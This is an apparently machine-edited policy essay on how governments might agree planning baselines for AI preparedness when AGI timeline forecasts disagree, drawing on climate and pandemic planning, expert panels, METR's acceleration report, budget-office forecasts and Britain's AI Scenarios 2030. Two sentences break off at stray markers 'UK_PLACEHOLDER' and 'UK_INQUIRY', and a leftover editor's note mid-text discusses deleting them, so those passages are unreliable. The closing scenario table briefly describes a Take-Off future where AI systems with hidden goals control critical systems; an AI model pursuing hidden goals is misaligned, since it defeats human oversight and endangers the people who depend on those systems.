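# Agreed planning baselines for government preparedness when expert forecasts of AI capabilities disagree

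## What a planning baseline is and why governments agree on one

A planning baseline is the set of assumptions about an uncertain future that several public bodies agree to plan on. It can be one number or a small group of contrasting futures. American agencies write their budget requests on one set of economic assumptions, British emergency planners work from one agreed version of the next pandemic, and since January 2026 the French environmental code has included a path of future warming that the country should adapt to. In each case the public bodies have to act without knowing for certain what will happen. They also have to act together, because a sea wall does little good if the neighbouring council has built a lower one.

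Artificial intelligence raises the same difficulty, because expert forecasts are years or decades apart. Much of the disagreement is about when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive. Definitions differ, but AGI is roughly AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive work. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, found that some credible forecasters expected AGI within one to four years, while the median answer in a large expert survey was 2047 for a similar milestone. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026), an account of a round table of about 80 people from government, industry and research, describes American preparations as fragmented and directed largely at today's systems.

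### Figures, forecasts, targets and thresholds

A planning figure is the single number in a baseline, such as the year by which a government intends to be ready for some capability. It need not be anyone's best guess, and people regularly mistake it for other kinds of number. A recent British exchange of letters about the climate contains several of these kinds of number side by side.

In *Letter from Emma Hardy MP to Baroness Brown*, Hardy (2025), a junior environment minister, asked the Climate Change Committee, the government's statutory adviser, what minimum level of warming departments should plan for, and by when. The Climate Change Committee (2025) answered that the country should prepare, at a minimum, for the weather extremes that would come with 2°C of warming above preindustrial levels by 2050. The Committee's letter also gives a central estimate of around 2°C at some point in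 the 2050s and a high-end possibility of 4°C by 2100, and refers to the long-term goal of the Paris Agreement, which the Committee still thought achievable. Defra, the environment department, announced in its post *Building a more resilient UK* (2026) that ministers had adopted the 2°C minimum for the whole of government in July 2026.

A forecaster judges how likely various outcomes are and is responsible for the accuracy of that judgement. The full forecast is a probability distribution, and the central estimate is its middle, usually the median, which is the value as likely to be exceeded as not. Other points on the distribution are given as quantiles. For example, the 10% quantile of an arrival date is the date with a 10% chance of earlier arrival. The planning figure is a decision rather than an estimate, and a government may set it at the median, or well before the median if preparing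 too late would do more harm than preparing too early.

A policy target is an outcome that a government wants to bring about, such as the Paris goal. Hardy's letter sensibly puts the planning assumption before the target. Ministers would first decide how much warming to plan for, then choose how resilient the country should be under it. People easily confuse the two. Some readers took the Committee's advice as an admission that the world had given up on 1.5°C, and a scientist quoted by the Science Media Centre had to explain that it was ordinary prudence: "We can't guarantee 1.5, so let's adapt to a higher level." A department that plans for a powerful AI system by 2030 can likewise expect some people to think it is predicting the system and others to think it is welcoming it.

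A planning figure can be written into a legal code while other rules set the binding duties. This makes it different from a regulatory threshold, which is a number that triggers a legal duty. The French ecology ministry's *La trajectoire de réchauffement de référence pour l’adaptation au changement climatique* (2026) sets out a reference path of 2.7°C of warming in mainland France and Corsica by 2050 and 4°C by 2100. A decree put the path into the environmental code. According to the French government's summary of its public consultation, respondents in 21 contributions regretted that the draft decree did not make the path legally enforceable, while those in three were glad that it would not be enforceable at first. The ministry plans to write the path into the rules for each sector one at a time.

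Emergency planners use a harsher kind of figure, the reasonable worst case. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) defines it as the worst plausible version of a risk once planners have set aside the highly unlikely extremes. For a pandemic, it assumes that half the population falls ill. The government puts the chance of such a pandemic at between 5% and 25% over five years, so it thinks the event less likely than not and plans for it all the same. When swine flu turned out milder than the planned-for case in 2009, the UK_PLACEHOLDER

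The UK government's *National Risk Register* (2010) recorded the mismatch between the planning figure and the outcome, and kept pandemic disease as the highest risk on its chart. Unlike a forecaster who missed by that much, the planners had nothing to retract, because they had not predicted the outcome. A reviewer cannot conclude from the outcome alone that they chose the figure badly, and so needs their reasons in writing.

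Some baselines are scenario sets rather than single figures. A scenario set is several contrasting futures that planners use together to test their plans, usually without assigning probabilities. The five futures in the Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) are an example. Scenario sets suit deep uncertainty, which is when the parties to a decision do not know, or cannot agree on, the probabilities or the model that produces them.

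### One capability, three dates

Suppose that in 2026 three government departments must all prepare for an AI system that can run the control room of the national electricity grid with no human staff. Once it exists, the grid company will probably lay off its controllers, and the government wants a fallback in case the system fails. The energy department expects the capability in 2028 and pays for back-up control rooms. The interior ministry expects it in 2033 and schedules an emergency law for that year that would let ministers order a return to manual control. The education department expects it in 2045 and plans to have a reserve of trained controllers by then.

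| Capability arrives | Back-up rooms | Emergency law | Reserve controllers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2028 | Ready | 5 years late | 17 years late |
| 2033 | Idle for 5 years | Ready | 12 years late |
| 2045 | Idle for 17 years | Unused for 12 years | Ready |

Each department is ready on its own date, but the fallback needs all three parts, so the government as a whole is not ready until 2045, even though it starts paying in 2026. Even if the energy department turns out to be exactly right, the country will have only empty rooms in 2028.

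If all three departments agree on 2045 and the capability arrives in 2030, their budgets, staffing and legal powers will be consistent with each other, but the country will have no rooms, no law and no reserve. Had the departments planned for different dates, the country would at least have had the rooms, and officials might have found some retired controllers to staff them. Agreeing on a date that is much too early wastes money, because three departments pay for idle preparations instead of one.

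Agreeing on a date does not by itself make it more accurate, and if the date is wrong, everyone is wrong in the same direction at the same time. How much that matters depends on whether the preparations rely on each other. Control rooms are nearly useless without controllers, so planning for different dates gives little protection there. But if one department builds back-up control rooms and another buys generators that keep hospitals running without the grid, either measure would help without the other. Planning for different dates then makes it more likely that at least one is in place when needed.

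### What sharing a figure buys, and what it costs

The three-department problem has arisen in American climate regulation. Until 2009, according to the Congressional Research Service (2016), federal agencies mostly used different values for the social cost of carbon, which is the damage in money terms from an extra ton of carbon dioxide. Two agencies could therefore put different values on the same ton of emissions when deciding whether a rule was worth its cost. The government set up a working group to make the estimates consistent across agencies (White House, 2015).

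Consistency matters most when departments compete for money. A finance ministry that receives three bids resting on three arrival dates cannot easily tell whether the largest reflects the greatest need or just the earliest date. The American budget office removes that problem for economic forecasts by fiat: OMB's *Section 31—Policies, Laws, and Other General Requirements for Budget Estimates* (2025) requires all budget materials to be consistent with the assumptions it supplies. British risk planners do something similar. In a document that the UK_INQUIRY

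According to material published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), officials first agree on a reasonable worst case. A central unit then sends departments a spreadsheet and guidance so that they rate that scenario's likelihood and impact in the same way.

A shared figure can also be audited. GAO's *Regulatory Impact Analysis* (2014), a review by Congress's auditors, reconstructed how the carbon group had reached its numbers. Six agencies and several White House offices had worked by consensus, run three existing academic models and given each equal weight. The auditors could do this largely because the group had written down its method, although budget officials told them that no rule required such an informal group to document its proceedings.

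The carbon figure also illustrates the drawbacks of an agreed number. In 2013 the same group reran updated versions of the same models, and its estimates rose by about 50%. Updating the models was a good reason to revise the estimates, but the size of the change showed how uncertain the earlier ones had been. Analysts who copy an official number into a spreadsheet seldom include that uncertainty. The problem is especially bad with dates, because "2033" looks like something that somebody knows. Several participants in the Federation of American Scientists round table cautioned against treating any single AI timeline as a firm basis for policy, and Sarma and colleagues prefer that planners use forecasts to structure scenarios rather than settle on a point estimate.

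A common figure also makes political pressure easier to apply. A later GAO report records that a 2017 executive order disbanded the carbon group and withdrew its guidance, which changed the instructions for every agency at once. In New Zealand, the climate minister, Watts (2026), told local councils that some of them might be relying on high-end emissions scenarios and imposing unnecessary costs on ratepayers. Councils must now name their "primary planning assumption", explain it and disclose how much any higher-end assumption adds to the cost. The requirement is reasonable as a record-keeping rule, and over-preparation does take money from roads and water pipes, but the rule puts the burden of proof on councils that want to prepare for more.

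A government can adopt one baseline and still show where forecasters disagree. The White House's *Economic Assumptions* (2026), the chapter that presents the figures behind the federal budget, compares them with other prominent forecasts. Agencies have to budget on the official figures, but anyone can look up who disagrees with them. It is harder to say whether doubters inside an agency get as good a hearing as well-known outside forecasters.

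### Lead time

How early a government needs a figure depends on lead time, the time a preparation takes from decision to readiness. The latest safe starting date is the planning figure minus the lead time. The Climate Change Committee chose 2050 for its climate advice partly because some measures, such as reservoirs, take so long to build that a nearer date would leave them out.

If, in the grid example, the back-up rooms take two years to build, the emergency law three to draft and the reserve controllers six to train, then with a planning figure of 2033 the government must start training in 2027, drafting in 2030 and building in 2031. With a figure of 2045, those dates become 2039, 2042 and 2043. The choice between 2033 and 2045 is therefore urgent only for training the controllers. Ministers can leave the law and the rooms for a few years to see whether forecasters move closer to agreement,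 if they think arrival before 2033 is unlikely enough to accept the risk.

Training that starts in 2027 produces controllers in 2033 at the soonest, so disagreement over whether the capability will arrive in 2029 or 2031 does not affect when training should begin. In either case, planners would need to start at once and find a stopgap. The chance that the capability will arrive before controllers trained from a later start are ready can change the decision. Planners can sometimes also shorten the lead time by doing the slow and cheap parts first, and Watts asks councils to stage investment in this way where practical.

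A government that wants an agreed figure for AI still has to settle three questions. The first is how to set the figure, given the harm that delay and over-preparation would each do. The second is how to produce the synthesis behind it, including who gathers the forecasts, how they question the experts, and how they combine the answers into a pooled distribution (a single probability distribution made from several). The third is whether the agreement leaves room for dissent, so that a forecaster who thinks the official date is ten years wrong can still put the reasons on record and have someone act on them if new evidence supports them.

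---

The text above contains two stray markers, "UK_PLACEHOLDER" and "UK_INQUIRY", just before the correct source markers S21 and S5. Both stray markers and this note can be deleted.

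## How far AI forecasts disagree, and why

A government that set a planning baseline for AI at the end of 2026 would have to reconcile forecasts ranging from 2027 to the second half of the century. Part of the spread arises because forecasters use the same term for different things. The rest is real disagreement about whether today's methods will keep working, how much AI can speed up its own development, and how quickly others will adopt the results.

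### The forecasts

The broadest regular source of AI forecasts is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The Forecasting Research Institute runs the panel and announced it in November 2025 with 339 experts from computer science, the AI industry, economics and AI policy. The institute puts the same questions to members of the public and to superforecasters, generalists with an unusually good record of prediction.

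*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) gives the panel's most recent figures on AGI, from 20 April to 11 May 2026. It defined AGI as a system on sale that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks. The system could cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming that they did, the experts' central estimate was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' central estimate was 2047.

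An expert who gave exactly these answers would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at 40% (half of 80%), and would not reach an even chance until the late 2050s. Readers who overlook the 80% can easily mistake 2050 for the even-chance date.

The AI Futures Project, the small group behind *AI 2027*, expects much faster progress. *AI 2027* is a scenario from April 2025 in which AI takes over its own development during 2027. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, the group's forecast of 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all thought that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development by much. They mean AI so good that a company would rather have it and no human researchers than the world's best researchers and no AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually every task would arrive before 2028.

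Differences in definition cannot account for the gap between the panel and the AI Futures Project. The panel's AGI only has to beat nine professionals in ten. Lifland and colleagues forecast AI that beats top experts at virtually everything, a harder target, yet they expect it about two decades sooner. The panel's extra conditions about price and sale might add a few years to its forecast. Timing also matters, because the panel answered in the spring, before the evidence that most changed the AI Futures Project's forecasts came out, and some panel members may have changed their minds since.

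Leaders of AI companies tend to give early dates. Sarma and colleagues record that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, predicted in January 2026 that models would perform at the level of a Nobel laureate in several fields within one to two years. OpenAI has said that it is making strong progress towards an AI researcher by March 2028, according to *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express. These companies can see unreleased models, but they also have products and shares to sell. Scripps News reported in *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that Anthropic was preparing to list on the stock market in November. But Amodei had called in September for the whole industry to slow down, which is hard to explain as an attempt to raise the share price.

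Other forecasts fall in between. On Metaculus, a site that pools its users' predictions, the median date for AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. Sarma and colleagues caution that such sites need a test for AGI that can be settled cleanly, which tends to lower the bar and make the dates earlier. In *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI*, Negele, Juijn and colleagues (2025) thought AGI plausible between 2030 and 2040, or even earlier. *My AI Opinions*, a June 2026 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives one person's estimate of the chance that AI will be able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs as 25% by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045.

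| Date of forecast | Forecasters | What has to arrive | When |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | AI researchers, in Sarma and colleagues | Machines better than people at every task | Median 2047 |
| 2023 | AI researchers, in Sarma and colleagues | Full automation of labour | Median 2116 |
| Early 2026 | Metaculus users, in Sarma and colleagues | AGI by the site's own test | Median about 2033 |
| Spring 2026 | LEAP experts, in Forecasting Research Institute | AGI by the panel's definition | Median 2050, if before 2100 |
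| Spring 2026 | Superforecasters, in Forecasting Research Institute | AGI by the panel's definition | Median 2047, if before 2100 |
| June 2026 | Astral Codex Ten | AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | Median 2034 |
| November 2026 | Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably 2027 |
| November 2026 | Lifland and colleagues | AI better than top experts at virtually every task | 35–65% before 2028 |

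### One name, several questions

The two 2023 figures in the table come from the same survey but are hard to reconcile. AI researchers expected machines to beat people at every task by 2047, but expected full automation of jobs only by 2116. A job is a bundle of tasks, so machines that beat people at every task could do every job. Much of the 69-year gap probably comes from the wording of the questions. Sarma and colleagues attribute the later date to the need for economic deployment as well as capability, but the questionnaire told respondents to consider what would be feasible and leave adoption aside. A minister given either date in 2023 would have received an honest summary of what AI researchers expected.

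The two medians had also shifted by 13 and 48 years since a similar survey one year earlier, which produced 2060 and 2164. Both moved in the same direction, which is some evidence that researchers really had changed their minds, but the size of the change is much harder to interpret.

Professional forecasters also make mistakes with wording. The Forecasting Research Institute's first LEAP report gave 23% as the probability of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* pointed out that the institute had asked experts what share of the panel would pick the rapid scenario in 2030 as the best description of events. An expert could be sure that progress will be moderate and still expect 23% of colleagues to call it rapid. According to a comment under its *Introducing LEAP* (2025), the institute corrected the wording but maintained that its main findings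 stood.

Some forecasts appear to disagree only because they predict different stages of AI's development and use. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists (usually inside the company that built it), when it is widely deployed, and when it measurably changes the economy or security. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right.

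The same person can give very different dates for when AI could do most knowledge work and when it will be widely used to do it. The Astral Codex Ten post gives a median of 2034 for AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, but only an even chance that AI will be doing half of those jobs within ten years after that, which puts the wider change around the mid-2040s. A cybersecurity agency has to be ready for the earlier date, because a dangerous capability can do harm before most firms have bought it, while an employment ministry may have longer. The agencies therefore have to agree on what their figure measures before they debate what it should be.

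### Whether today's methods are enough

The central technical dispute is about scaling, which means improving AI models by training them with more computing power and more data. Performance has improved along fairly predictable curves as developers have scaled up by several orders of magnitude. Those who expect scaling to lead to AGI see no principled reason for this improvement to stop, and think that artificially generated data can make up for shortages of human writing. They consider AGI realistic in the 2020s or early 2030s.

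Others expect scaling to stop improving AI systems, or to keep raising test scores without producing general intelligence. The computer scientist Yann LeCun argues that language models lack an internal model of the world and cannot plan, and has proposed a different design. Good training text is also finite, and Sarma and colleagues cite an estimate that developers will use up high-quality public human text between 2026 and 2032. The most pessimistic version of the argument holds that today's systems can neither reach AGI nor invent the methods that would. In that case, automating AI research would not help much, because the missing ideas would still have to come from people.

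Forecasters' dates sometimes differ less than their rhetoric suggests. LeCun said in 2024 that human-level AI would take "several years if not a decade", though he allowed that it could take much longer. A planner with a ten-year construction project would treat that estimate as a short timeline.

Part of the sceptical case has also weakened since. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, had doubted that language models were much good at producing insights near the frontier of human knowledge, but dropped the objection once they began solving important open problems in mathematics. It is less clear how far that success carries over to work where nobody can quickly check the answer. Sarma and colleagues think the most informative evidence will come from training runs costing $10 billion or more, particularly from how the resulting models handle unfamiliar kinds of task.

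### Whether AI will speed up its own development

If AI can do AI research, each advance may speed up the next. Some forecasters expect this to happen gradually, with each improvement visible in the outside world before the next. Others think a company could compress years of progress into months, largely out of sight. A third group expects shortages of hardware, data or ideas to limit the pace even when AI does most of the research.

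On 5 November 2026, METR, an American nonprofit that tests AI models, published an 11-week investigation of Anthropic. According to The Indian Express, METR estimated that the company's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI itself.

This was the biggest reason Lifland and colleagues moved their dates. They took the report to mean that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. Extrapolating the recent pace gave a superhuman researcher by the end of 2027, and a projection from the productivity gains that staff reported gave mid-2028. The runs of the group's own model that matched the 1.7 figure gave a median of February 2027. The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of them start from data about one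 company.

Karthik Tadepalli read the same METR report, at first largely endorsed it, and then had second thoughts. In Tadepalli (2026), *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, he makes three main objections:

- The report concerns the automation of AI research. People with long timelines often accept that AI research will be automated, but expect progress in other fields to wait for data that only those fields can supply. METR's findings do not bear on that step.
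- Anthropic has probably given its researchers more computing power for experiments, which would explain part of the speed-up without any help from AI.
- The productivity gains that staff reported are too large to believe. If AI made each researcher seven times faster, Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers than lose its best models. When OpenAI asked its own researchers about trade-offs of this kind, their answers implied a gain of about 1.3 times.

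The last comparison is weaker than it seems because OpenAI's researchers were comparing its newest AI with an older model, not with having no AI. METR had also treated the staff polls as very loose evidence. The first objection is the strongest, but it mostly doesn't affect the forecast of a superhuman AI researcher. A government could accept this objection and still need to prepare for AI companies that run largely without human researchers.

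The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz falls between the two positions. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He thinks a plan is bad if it assumes this cannot happen in 2027, or if it has no fallback in case it takes longer.

### Whether the economy will follow

Sceptics about adoption often accept that AI will become very capable, but they expect regulation, liability, the limits of robotics and the time it takes to reorganise firms to delay its effects. American factories took two to four decades to turn electrification into sector-wide gains. Those who expect faster adoption reply that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, and that a sufficiently capable AI could help firms reorganise around it. The early user numbers are weak evidence for fast adoption by firms, because signing up for a chatbot takes far less work than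 rebuilding a factory.

In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a 2026 working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues tried to separate beliefs about AI from beliefs about the economy. They surveyed academic economists, AI company employees, AI policy researchers, superforecasters and the public. Each respondent gave probabilities for slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, then forecast the American economy both overall and within each scenario. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. The researchers told respondents that the scenarios described what AI could do, and that real-world use might lag.

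Economists put the probability of moderate or rapid AI progress at 61.4% on average. But the median respondent in every group expected annual economic growth of only 2.5%, compared with 2.0% in typical official and private medium-run forecasts. Under the rapid scenario, economists expected growth of 3.5% and a fall in labour force participation from 62% to 55% by 2050. These changes are large, but the United States has had similar growth and participation rates before.

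Karger and colleagues found that experts disagreed about long-run outcomes mostly because they had different beliefs about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less because they had different beliefs about the pace of AI progress. Experts also disagreed more within each group than between groups, so inviting one economist and one AI engineer to a meeting would not capture the range of views.

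Economists' published estimates of AI's effect on growth are just as far apart. Karger and colleagues cite a calculation by Daron Acemoglu that AI will add about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth in the near term. They also cite Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who give roughly even odds that AI able to replace human labour broadly would bring explosive growth by 2100. An employment ministry and a finance ministry could therefore agree on when AGI will arrive and still plan for very different labour markets.

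### Disagreement that survives argument

Experts may still disagree after a well-run meeting with agreed definitions and the same briefing papers. Sarma and colleagues report that people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines and risk. This is an observation by researchers who know the field, not the result of a controlled experiment, but the METR report is a good example of it. Scripps News reported that METR's own team had some disagreements about the findings.

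*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) splits the variation in experts' forecasts into the uncertainty each expert expressed and the disagreement between experts. Each made up about half. The experts all answered the same questions, so differing definitions can't fully explain their disagreement. Even if they had all agreed, a planner would still have faced about half of the original variation.

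*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes the closest thing to an experiment. In 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute had 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics argue for eight weeks about the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This is a different question from when AGI will arrive. The worried group's median fell from 25% to 20% and the sceptics' rose from 0.1% to 0.12%, which narrowed the gap from 250-fold to about 170-fold.

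The institute had chosen the participants because they disagreed, so an ordinary panel might converge more. But eight weeks is far longer than any government committee is likely to spend on the question, and by the end both sides must have known each other's arguments. Sarma and colleagues note that superforecasters and domain experts in a larger 2022 tournament also still disagreed substantially about AI risk after months of structured discussion.

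The 2023 groups disagreed much less about the distant future. The worried participants put the chance of a very bad outcome from AI within the next thousand years at about 40%, and the sceptics put it at about 30%. Much of their disagreement was about how soon things would happen, which a planning baseline has to settle.

### Who has been right so far

The 2022 tournament of 80 experts and 89 superforecasters also produced forecasts that can now be checked against events. The Forecasting Research Institute published a first study of their accuracy in September 2025. The most striking miss was on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. AI reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. Superforecasters had given that a 2.3% chance, and domain experts 8.6%.

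Both groups thought it very unlikely, but the experts did better. Someone who had trusted the two groups equally and had no other evidence should now favour the experts by nearly four to one on questions of this kind (8.6 divided by 2.3). This is useful evidence, but it comes from one event. Each further result on a mathematics test would add less, because a forecaster who underrates AI on one such test will probably underrate it on the others.

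Later forecasts have also mostly underestimated AI progress. In the spring of 2026, the LEAP experts forecast AI's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that an AI system can complete at a given success rate. They expected the best model to reach 3.4 hours on software tasks, at 80% success, by the end of the year. METR measured 3.1 hours on 8 May, three days before the survey closed. Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, and that METR's staff had not expected a substantial acceleration either.

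The panel's forecast for the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of unsolved questions in mathematics, is harder to grade. In the late summer of 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) asked 277 experts for the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, one of them by 2040. The median answer was 60%. A quarter of the experts said 81% or more, and another quarter said 30% or less. A single outcome can show which of those two quarters came closer, but it cannot show whether 60% was right.

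The AI Futures Project's record is a reason for governments not to rely on whoever gives the earliest date. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in their own scenario, and later raised the figure to about 75%. Around the turn of the year the group had pushed its dates later, putting superintelligence in 2034, as The Independent reported in *AI 'could be last technology humanity ever builds'*.

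The group then reversed direction and moved its dates earlier. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), Kokotajlo's median for AI that could replace a company's software engineers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) moved the dates slightly earlier again. It also admitted to "huge weaknesses" in forecasting from time horizons, since nobody knew what length of task would correspond to replacing programmers. Less than three months later, the METR report described an acceleration that even the group's most aggressive model had given a less than 4% chance.

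Lifland and colleagues deserve credit for publishing their errors. But when a model gives a 4% chance to something that happens, the model is probably flawed, and they could not reach firm conclusions about how. AI moved faster in 2026 than they expected, but this does not show that their forecast for 2027 is right.

The misses are also weak evidence about adoption. The Olympiad result is consistent with a forecast that AI would win medals while growth stayed near its trend. Skill at short-range forecasting may not settle the matter either. De Neufville reports that AI systems had probably matched skilled human forecasters on one standard benchmark by July 2026, but neither people nor AI systems have a record of forecasting unprecedented events decades away.

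A department can reasonably give more weight to forecasters who have done well on questions close to its own. No forecaster has such a record for the grid control room in the earlier example, because no forecast of that kind has reached its target date yet.

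## When one figure is needed and when scenarios serve better

When forecasts differ this much and no track record shows which to trust, officials should first ask whether they need a single number. Some decisions require one. A finance ministry has to publish a deficit, so it must subtract one revenue total from one spending total, and both depend on how fast the economy grows. An engineer ordering a back-up control room for the electricity grid has to specify how many desks it will hold.

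Other decisions don't need an agreed figure. The energy department can decide today who would take charge if an AI system running the grid failed. Debating the date first would only delay that decision, since the answer would be much the same whether the system arrives in 2028 or 2045.

### How budget offices put AI into one forecast

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) makes the economic forecasts that the US Congress uses for the budget. CBO (2026) aims for the middle of the range of likely outcomes, assuming current laws stay in place. It has to pick some figure for AI, because leaving AI out would amount to forecasting no effect.

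*How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) reports that the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) added a small amount for AI, 0.1 percentage points a year, to its projection of productivity growth over the coming decade. The measure is total factor productivity, the output that firms get from a given amount of labour and capital, and it covers businesses outside farming, about three-quarters of the economy. After ten years, the addition would be about 1% more output from the same inputs. CBO has published no AI figure for later decades.

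CBO's reasons have more to do with firms than with AI. Quartz's *Trump's tariffs amount to self-inflicted blows that will drag down the economy* quotes CBO as expecting the generative AI already on the market to make businesses more efficient, but gradually, because firms usually take years to build a new technology into their work. CBO also says AI might only keep innovation going at the pace of the past two decades. That possibility deserves more attention than it usually gets. Dynan and colleagues cite evidence that American output per person has grown at a fairly steady rate for 150 years as one major technology after another arrived. If AI is another such technology, the trend already includes much of its effect.

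The weak point in CBO's economic forecast is that it covers the spread of AI already on the market, which leaves out most of what worries people who expect early dates. CBO finalised the forecast on 3 December 2025, eleven months before METR reported that AI was speeding up its own development. Columbia Gorge News reported that Douglas Elmendorf, a former CBO director and one of the three economists above, said he would now include a bigger boost from AI.

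Nobody will be able to tell from the size of the economy in 2036 whether the AI adjustment of 0.1 percentage points a year was right. CBO's *The Economic Outlook for 2026 to 2036 in 17 Slides* (2026) gives a two-thirds chance that nominal growth will average between 2.7% and 5.1% a year through 2036, a range 24 times as wide as the adjustment.

A larger AI effect would change the budget a great deal. CBO (2026) projects a deficit of 6.7% of GDP in 2036. Harris, Mehrotra and Overcash (2026), in *Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US?*, estimate that a once-in-a-generation productivity shock could cut the deficit by about 5 percentage points of GDP by then, though side effects such as longer lives and displaced workers could offset more than half of the gain. CBO's routine tests show much smaller budget changes. Each of the four adverse economic scenarios in CBO's *How Changes in Economic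 Conditions Might Affect the Federal Budget* (2026) raised the ten-year deficit by less than 2%.

Dynan and colleagues looked further ahead with four AI scenarios, but did not assign them probabilities because doing so seemed "exceedingly difficult". In the mildest scenario, AI adds another 0.5 percentage points a year to productivity growth and everyone's income rises in proportion. After 30 years, federal debt is 39 percentage points of GDP lower than the 175% in CBO's long-run projection. But 30 of those 39 points arise because government spending grows more slowly than the economy, and the three economists doubt that voters would accept this. Any baseline that holds policy fixed can produce a poor forecast in this way, even when the arithmetic is correct.

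CBO still publishes a single figure, mostly because Congress uses the baseline for comparisons. If CBO's growth forecast is slightly wrong, it is wrong both with and without a proposed tax cut, so much of the error cancels out when CBO estimates the cut's cost. The error does not cancel out when Congress asks whether the country can afford its debts.

The people who use a planning figure also have to agree on it. CBO expects growth of 1.8% a year through 2036, while the administration expects 3.0%, according to AEI's *The Congressional Budget Office's Updated Projections*. After ten years, the economy would be about 12% larger under the administration's forecast than under CBO's. Congress uses CBO's assumptions to judge budgets that agencies wrote using the administration's.

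Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), an independent forecaster, has the same task over a shorter period. Its *Economic and fiscal outlook* (2026), published in October, gives a central forecast for the five years to 2031–32 and tests it with an alternative economic scenario. LBC's *UK growth forecast slashed to 1% for next year* gives the central forecasts as 1% growth in 2027 and 1.6% to 1.8% a year from 2028 to 2031. Energy prices and the war with Iran caused most of the changes since the previous forecast. Hargreaves Lansdown's *Autumn Budget 2026 explained* (2026) notes that the OBR left its long-run growth rates unchanged.

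The OBR has estimated that AI could raise productivity growth by up to 0.8 percentage points over the next decade, according to AllMind's *AI May Help Britain's Economy, But Not Soon Enough for Labour*, a summary on a market-news site. Moore's *OBR Cuts UK GDP And Productivity Growth Forecast* gives the OBR's November 2025 projection of trend productivity growth as 1.0% in 2030, so the full boost would nearly double it. But the OBR regards its AI estimate as highly uncertain and expects most of the effect in the second half of the decade, after its forecast ends.

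A five-year forecast can leave out most of an effect that the forecasters themselves think may be large. The OBR's number suits a chancellor who has to meet a borrowing target in 2030, but a department planning a reservoir or a six-year training scheme would be wrong to conclude from it that AI hardly matters.

### Five British futures

The British government also has official AI scenarios with no central estimate. The Government Office for Science published *AI Scenarios 2030* in June, working with the AI Security Institute and the technology department. Angela McLean, the government's chief scientific adviser, hopes departments will use the scenarios as a shared baseline for long-term planning.

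The office built the scenarios from what it calls critical uncertainties, which are factors that matter a lot for the future of AI and that nobody can predict well. It worked out the method in 2023 with more than 70 experts, for an earlier set of scenarios that the new one replaces. That set started from five uncertainties with two extreme outcomes each, which gave 32 possible combinations. The office checked every outcome against every other and threw out the combinations that made no sense, leaving 13. The experts then voted for the five they found most varied and informative.

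For 2026 the office rewrote the evidence and the scenarios, and separated job losses from adoption, because AI can spread widely without replacing many workers. The six uncertainties are now:

- how capable AI becomes
- who controls the best models and who can use them
- whether AI stays secure and under control
- how widely people and firms adopt it
- how many workers it displaces
- how far countries cooperate

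The five scenarios fall into three capability trajectories, in which progress slows, continues or takes off. Each scenario has a score from 1 to 5 on each of six dimensions.

| Scenario | Trajectory | AI by 2030 | The world around it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Slow Burn | Slows | Beats people at a minority of cognitive tasks | Limited adoption, few job losses, most harms contained |
| Open Frontier | Slows | As in Slow Burn | Freely downloadable models nearly match the best, and misuse is widespread |
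| Augmented Growth | Continues | Matches most people at most cognitive tasks | People stay involved in most work, many new jobs, an economic boom |
| Transformation Economy | Continues | As in Augmented Growth | Mass displacement of office workers, profits largely go abroad |
| Take-Off | Takes off | Beats experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | An arms race, and AI systems with hidden goals control critical systems |

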